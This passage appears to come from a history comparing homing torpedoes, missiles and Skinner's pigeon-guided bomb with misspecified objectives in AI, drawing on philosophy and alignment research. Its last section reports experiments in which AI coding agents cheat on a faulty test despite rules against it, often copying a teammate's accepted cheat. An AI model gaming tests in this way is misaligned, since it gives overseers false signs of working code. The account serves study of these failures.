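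Tugby describes a difficulty that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised for such definitions in 1963. A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. Most people would say the cat is after a mouse, but it never catches one, and its crouching would fit just as well with waiting for a bird. When a goal is never reached, the behaviour alone doesn't show which of many possible goals it was. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

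As with the cat, an observer watching a FIDO circle in an empty sea cannot tell whether it is looking for a submarine, a fishing boat or a noisemaker.

One obvious way to identify what something was seeking is to ask what it would have done in other circumstances. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but as Scheffler noted, it would also have gone for a bowl of cream. One could insist that the cat had the mouse in mind and that the cream would only have distracted it. The same can't be said of FIDO, because no quantity in its circuit represented a submarine. Its behavior in other circumstances supports only the conclusion that it was seeking anything loud enough below its depth ceiling.

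One could argue that the ship was the T5's goal by calling the noisemaker an obstacle and saying that the torpedo would have reached the ship if nothing had interfered. Tugby explains why this kind of condition is hard to state. Nobody can list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is defined as whatever prevents the outcome, the claim becomes that the torpedo would reach the ship unless something stopped it, which is true of any torpedo and so doesn't identify its goal.

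It is also unclear which object is the obstacle. In the American trials, one T5 ran into the ship on its way to the noisemaker. If the goal was the ship, the run succeeded despite the decoy, but if the goal was the noisemaker, the ship got in the way.

Tugby thinks such problems give us reason to consider treating goal-directedness as a power, a real property directed at an outcome whether or not it ever happens. A lump of sugar, for example, is soluble even if it never gets wet. This view deals well with the case of a torpedo in an empty sea, since the torpedo could have the power without using it. But a power to reach ships and a power to reach loud noises would look the same until someone towed a noisemaker past, and the evidence would then favour the power to reach noises.

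In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau sees a more general fault in defining goals by behaviour. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side, so it passes the tests for plasticity and persistence, but nobody thinks it has a goal. By the same tests, a malfunctioning machine's goal would be whatever wrong state it kept returning to. Bedau attributes these failures to trying to describe goals without mentioning value.

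Appealing to value would give a reason to say the torpedo was seeking the ship, because sinking it was worth something to the German Navy and reaching some steel pipes was not. But the escort's crew would have preferred that the torpedo reach the pipes, so this answer needs to specify for whom the outcome is good.

### McShea's field of sound

Daniel McShea, a biologist and philosopher at Duke University, argues that something outside a torpedo directs it. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he argues that torpedoes, thermostats, developing embryos and people pursuing their aims share the same basic organisation, in which something moves within a larger structure that directs it. In *Teleology*, he identifies the structure that directs a homing torpedo as the field of sound spreading out from the target ship.

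Sound can redirect the torpedo from wherever it starts or strays within this field, which explains its plasticity and persistence. Because the field is already there, no future event has to act on the present. The torpedo also needs some freedom to wander, since it can only correct its course if it is able to leave it. The T5's slight zigzag toward a ship fits this description well.

The theory can explain why the torpedo turns toward a noisemaker, since the noisemaker changes the field, but it has more difficulty explaining why this is the wrong direction. The noise from every source in the water combines into one sound field, and nothing in that field marks part of the sound as the target's. Anyone who describes the field around "the target ship" must already have decided which object is the target.

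The strongest source of sound can also differ from place to place. Even when a ship tows a loud noisemaker, the ship's own noise is stronger near its propellers. If the sound field determines a torpedo's goal, a torpedo that came near the propellers would switch goals, even though nothing in its circuit or its crew's plans had changed.

The field does only part of the directing. A heat-seeking missile dropped into the same water would not follow the sound. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a later work on field theory, accepts that inner mechanisms are necessary too. Its example is a beetle that moves away from a pile of dung, which it could not do without its eyes, nerves and muscles. The T5's wide weave likewise depended on both its amplifier and the noise.

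In an empty sea, no sound is strong enough to direct FIDO, so the torpedo is not directed toward any vessel. It would still return to its set depth if a current pushed it up or down. On McShea's account, the steady increase in water pressure with depth could count as the field that directs it there.

### Where the error lies

The main views give these answers for a ship without a decoy, a ship with a noisemaker, and an empty sea:

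| View of the goal | Ship | Noisemaker | Empty sea | Where the error lies when a noisemaker draws the torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source of the guiding signals (Rosenblueth and Wiener) | Torpedo reaches its goal | Torpedo reaches its goal | No vessel is its goal, only a depth or a course | In the designers' intention, which did not match what they built |
| What its makers and users want (Taylor, Nahas) | Torpedo serves their goal | Torpedo fails them | Torpedo fails them | In the machine, judged by their purpose |
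| What the torpedo would pursue in other circumstances | Any loud source, including the ship | Any loud source, including the noisemaker | Any loud source, though none is there | In the surroundings if the noisemaker is an obstacle, otherwise nowhere |
| Where the surrounding field directs it (McShea) | Toward the ship | Toward the noisemaker | Toward no vessel | In the surroundings |

"The source of the signals" is the most useful answer for predicting where a torpedo will go, provided one also knows how the circuit responds to different kinds of noise. But that answer gives no reason to call the result a miss. The result is a miss only if someone wanted the torpedo to hit something else, and the people responsible for a weapon usually did not all want the same thing.

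Whether the two Exocets that struck *Atlantic Conveyor* hit the right target may depend on whether we go by the designers' intentions or the pilots'. The designers meant the missile to hit enemy ships, and both missiles did. But if Brooks is right that the Argentine pilots had aimed at the carrier *Hermes*, both missiles hit the wrong ship.

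## How far this was objective misspecification

By 1950 Norbert Wiener had accepted that the way a weapon works might direct it against people its designer never meant to harm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned more generally that if people use a machine they can't effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better make sure they have built into it "the purpose which we really desire" and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

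The warning applies when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to gather the information they need to step in. Wiener pointed out that human control is itself a feedback loop, so a switch is no use to an operator who can't tell when to press it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is set to produce as much as possible, and its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine prepares for nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may pursue a win on points even if the country doesn't survive.

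The T5 fits Wiener's condition well. The U-boat's crew could not recall it and were usually diving when it began to home. The German command was also slow to get feedback, and it kept recommending the torpedo based on hits that nobody had seen. But Wiener was mainly worried about machines that learn, such as the draughts programs of the 1950s that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He only briefly mentioned military machines that do not learn.

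### A machine that pursues part of what people value

Wiener did not explain why pursuing an imitation of a purpose should do harm rather than just less good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, offer a mathematical answer. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and a person values more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the machine maximizes it.

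Their example is a service that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The figures below use invented starting values and assume that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system treats revenue and engagement alike, and diversity and well-being alike.

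| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Even balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises at every stage. The true value rises with it at first, then falls well below where it started.

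Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a machine settles into a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something in the objective and score higher. They also prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off under two conditions. The first, compactness, means roughly that for any level of value, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leads to a result worse than that level. The second is that at least one attribute outside the objective can fall low enough.

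The philosopher Sven Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value is their sum, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone always ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each, although compactness holds in both cases. Beauty's floor of zero limited the damage. So the theorem shows that harm would follow if the floor were low enough, but the real floor may not be that low.

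Compactness is also too strict, because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can still do harm in a world with such a limit. Neth suggests instead a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some feature missing from the objective is now above its minimum, and that every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The invented starting position for the recommendation service meets this condition. The service started with a total of 18, and the best it could reach with well-being at zero is about 17.3.

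Homing weapons fit the model only partly. The Navy used propeller noise because it usually came from submarines, not because noise was one of several things it valued. That makes noise what Neth calls a correlated proxy, which the model does not directly cover. FIDO also did not use up anything else of value to get more noise. With better hydrophones, it would have found more submarines as well as more fishing boats, so there is no reason to expect the results to improve for a while and then collapse.

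The remedies fit these weapons better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the machine must leave unchanged any attributes its objective doesn't mention. FIDO's depth ceiling did something like this for friendly ships. Their other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective, which works if the machine changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Navies revised their torpedoes only between models, and nobody could revise a T5 during its seven-minute run.

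### The case for the comparison

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misspecification as giving a model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, so that it behaves in unintended ways. In one experiment it cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often. The report's description fits FIDO's use of propeller noise almost exactly, except that FIDO was not a trained model.

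Noise worked as a proxy for a submarine in the conditions the engineers had in mind, and FIDO did better against submarines than depth charges did. The proxy failed when something else made the noise, as with the prototype that went after a fishing boat. The engineers then kept the proxy and added limits by hand, such as depth ceilings and enabling runs.

The weapons also show that misspecification can occur in simple machines, although discussions of AI can make it sound like a problem that comes with intelligence. In FIDO, it took only four microphones, some amplifiers and two rudders.

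No AI researcher appears to have cited homing weapons as a precedent for misspecification, so the comparison is original to this history. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) comes closest, with an invented scenario in which a weapon tasked with reducing enemy presence by reducing the sound of gunfire begins to attack construction sites and fireworks. The paper presents this as a possible danger of future systems and does not mention that a torpedo had gone after the wrong noise about eighty years earlier.

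How many of the weapons count as misaligned depends on the definition, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contrasts several. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith applies it to behaviour that people did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If FIDO had a goal at all, it was to reach the loudest thing below 40 feet, and nobody wanted that for its own sake. Every FIDO was therefore arguably misaligned under the first definition, including the ones that sank submarines, while only the runs that went wrong could count under the second.

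The first definition captures something about the torpedoes, even though it may seem too broad. The fault was present in every successful attack, but nobody could have found it by studying those attacks. The definition would also cover a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, so a gap between goals can exist without mattering much.

### Where the comparison breaks down

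Engineers chose the signal that a homing weapon followed and wired its response, without any training. This rules out goal misgeneralization, one of the main ways that AI systems acquire unintended goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure of learning algorithms that can occur even when the designers have specified the right thing. The AIM-9P's reported trouble with Soviet flares looks similar, but there it was the engineers who generalized wrongly from American flares.

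The weapons also did not search for ways to satisfy their objectives. Carlsmith's earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that pursuing a proxy can itself break the link between the proxy and the intended behaviour, especially as the system gets more powerful. Nothing a T5 did caused a noisemaker to appear. FIDO's circuit could only move the rudders. If it had been able to try anything that increased the sound reaching its hydrophones, it might have learned to race its own motor and ignore submarines. This inability to search is probably the biggest difference from the AI systems that worry safety researchers, because a fixed circuit does not get better at exploiting a bad objective.

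Decoys also differ in that an enemy separated the signal from the target on purpose. Tricking a weapon seems closer to fraud than to a badly written objective, and Neth lists strategic interaction among the things the incomplete-objective model leaves out. Still, a decoy works only because the weapon follows a stand-in for the target. The objection also does not apply to the sun, the docks that attracted the Bat, or a U-boat that its own torpedo turned back toward, because no enemy arranged those.

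Finally, the designers knew about much of the problem. Shah and colleagues describe specification gaming, the more familiar route to unintended goals, as the result of a flaw that designers did not foresee. Engineers on both sides had foreseen that a torpedo might follow friendly vessels, and they accepted the risk. The weapons are therefore a poor example of careless design, but what they followed still differed from what navies wanted. The designers' foresight was also incomplete, since the Germans soon regretted the T5's short enabling run.

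### An error of sensing?

These failures can also be described as errors by a weapon whose objective was sound. The German Navy wanted to hit escorts, and the T5 misidentified a noisemaker as one. Similarly, a lookout who mistakes a whale for a submarine is still looking for submarines. Such errors would not count as misaligned behaviour on Carlsmith's definition, because they do not come from a problem with the objective.

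One way to test this description is to imagine giving each of them perfect senses and changing nothing else. The lookout would stop reporting whales. FIDO would still turn toward the fishing boat, because its hydrophones had correctly measured the boat as the loudest thing around. A device that recognised submarines would have helped, but it would also have changed what the torpedo steered toward, since no part of FIDO represented a submarine and used the hydrophones to find it.

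The T5's weave is different because it did come from a measurement error. Even without that fault, the circuit would have steered the torpedo more directly toward the noisemaker, which was still not what the German Navy wanted. The torpedo therefore had two separate problems, a measurement error and a misspecified objective.

The AIM-9P is harder to classify. If the account of it is accurate, its designers had built in a way to tell flares from aircraft, but it failed against Soviet flares. This can reasonably be called a sensing error, because the seeker was designed to make the distinction and got it wrong. Mistakes by imaging seekers, which compare what they detect with some description of an aircraft, may also be sensing errors. Misspecification better describes the failure of a torpedo that only compares loudness.

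### Pigeons that pecked for grain

One wartime homing system did learn. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed to steer a bomb with pigeons, and the American government paid for part of the work from June 1943. His 1960 account, *Pigeons in a Pelican*, describes the version designed for the Pelican, a gliding bomb then under development. A lens in the nose projected an image of the ground onto a plate, and a pigeon in a tight jacket pecked at the target in the image. Pecks at the centre left the controls unchanged. If the target drifted to one side, the pecks let more air through the valves on that side, and the difference in pressure steered the bomb back towards the target.

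This is FIDO's loop with a bird in place of the hydrophones. Skinner's team couldn't build a preference for ships or street corners into a pigeon, so they trained the birds by rewarding them with a few grains for pecking the right image. They then made the rewards less frequent until a bird would track a target for minutes without any. They also trained birds to ignore large patches that represented clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and to stay on one target while another was in view. Later they had three birds vote on the target and punished any bird that disagreed with the other two.

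A trained bird could go wrong in two ways that look the same from outside. The first is misspecification, where the fault lies in the reward. If the trainers gave grain for pecking anything shaped like a ship, a bird that pecked an enemy's dummy ship would be doing exactly what they had rewarded. The second is goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the trainers reward only correct pecks. If every ship in the training pictures had a white wake, the bird could learn to peck at wakes and make no mistakes in training, then fail to find a ship at anchor because it had no wake.

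The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a real case of the second kind. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The reward had been right, but during training the agent had earned the same score for going to that place as for getting the coin.

Skinner's team took some precautions against this. They tested whether birds trained on one pattern would respond to it upside down, in other sizes and colours, and against other backgrounds. The Pelican's test target was a stirrup-shaped pattern bulldozed into sandy soil in New Jersey, and the team flew over it to check that their training photographs looked right. Skinner described the system as "resistant to jamming" because it used ordinary light, while the guided bombs of the time used radio. Using light is no protection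 against a dummy ship. The pigeons were never tested in battle, because the government declined to extend the contract in January 1944.

Skinner kept 30 of the pigeons after the project ended, and wrote that the birds had "a strange interest in a feature of the New Jersey coast". After six years of inactivity, with the war over, they would still strike the target at once.

Learning more than the trainer rewarded is not always a fault. Skinner repeats a story that in the First World War British submarines released food in the English Channel until gulls learned to follow them. The gulls then followed German submarines as well, which had never fed them, and watchers on shore could look for the flock. For the gulls this was a mistake, but it was exactly what the British had hoped for. (The gulls could no more tell the two navies apart than FIDO could.)

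Pigeons also resemble modern AI more closely than the torpedoes do. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) describes reinforcement learning, the reward-based training used for the most advanced AI systems, as far more like how pigeons learn than how humans do.

### Agents that copied a cheat

A decoyed torpedo did not break any rule it had been given, and neither would a pigeon that pecked at wakes, but some AI systems do break their rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not finish the task honestly. They could cheat by making the program return the wrong answer that the faulty test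 expected.

The table gives results from four of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another AI, which almost always rejected it | 34% |

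This is active gaming, in which a system finds or adopts a way to score well that it has been told not to use. It differs from what the torpedoes did. The cheating agents had to write a program that produced the wrong answer on purpose, whereas a T5 only had to keep steering as usual. The agents also affected each other. One T5's encounter with a noisemaker had no effect on the next T5, which would turn toward the noisemaker anyway because it had the same circuit. Vaid's agents shared a design too, but their behavior varied greatly with what they had seen.

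Misspecification still played a part. The faulty test was a bad proxy for a correct program, and the agents in teams also read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. In effect, the agents had two conflicting objectives, one in the rules and one in the marking. It is less clear whether goal misgeneralization was involved, because Vaid used finished models without training them further, so the experiments can't show how the readiness to cheat arose.

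The experiments are a limited guide to AI agents in general. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also varied by model: Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. No homing weapon in this history could report a problem with its target. When a T5 reached a noisemaker, the crew that had fired it, by then underwater, might well have reported the explosion as a hit.
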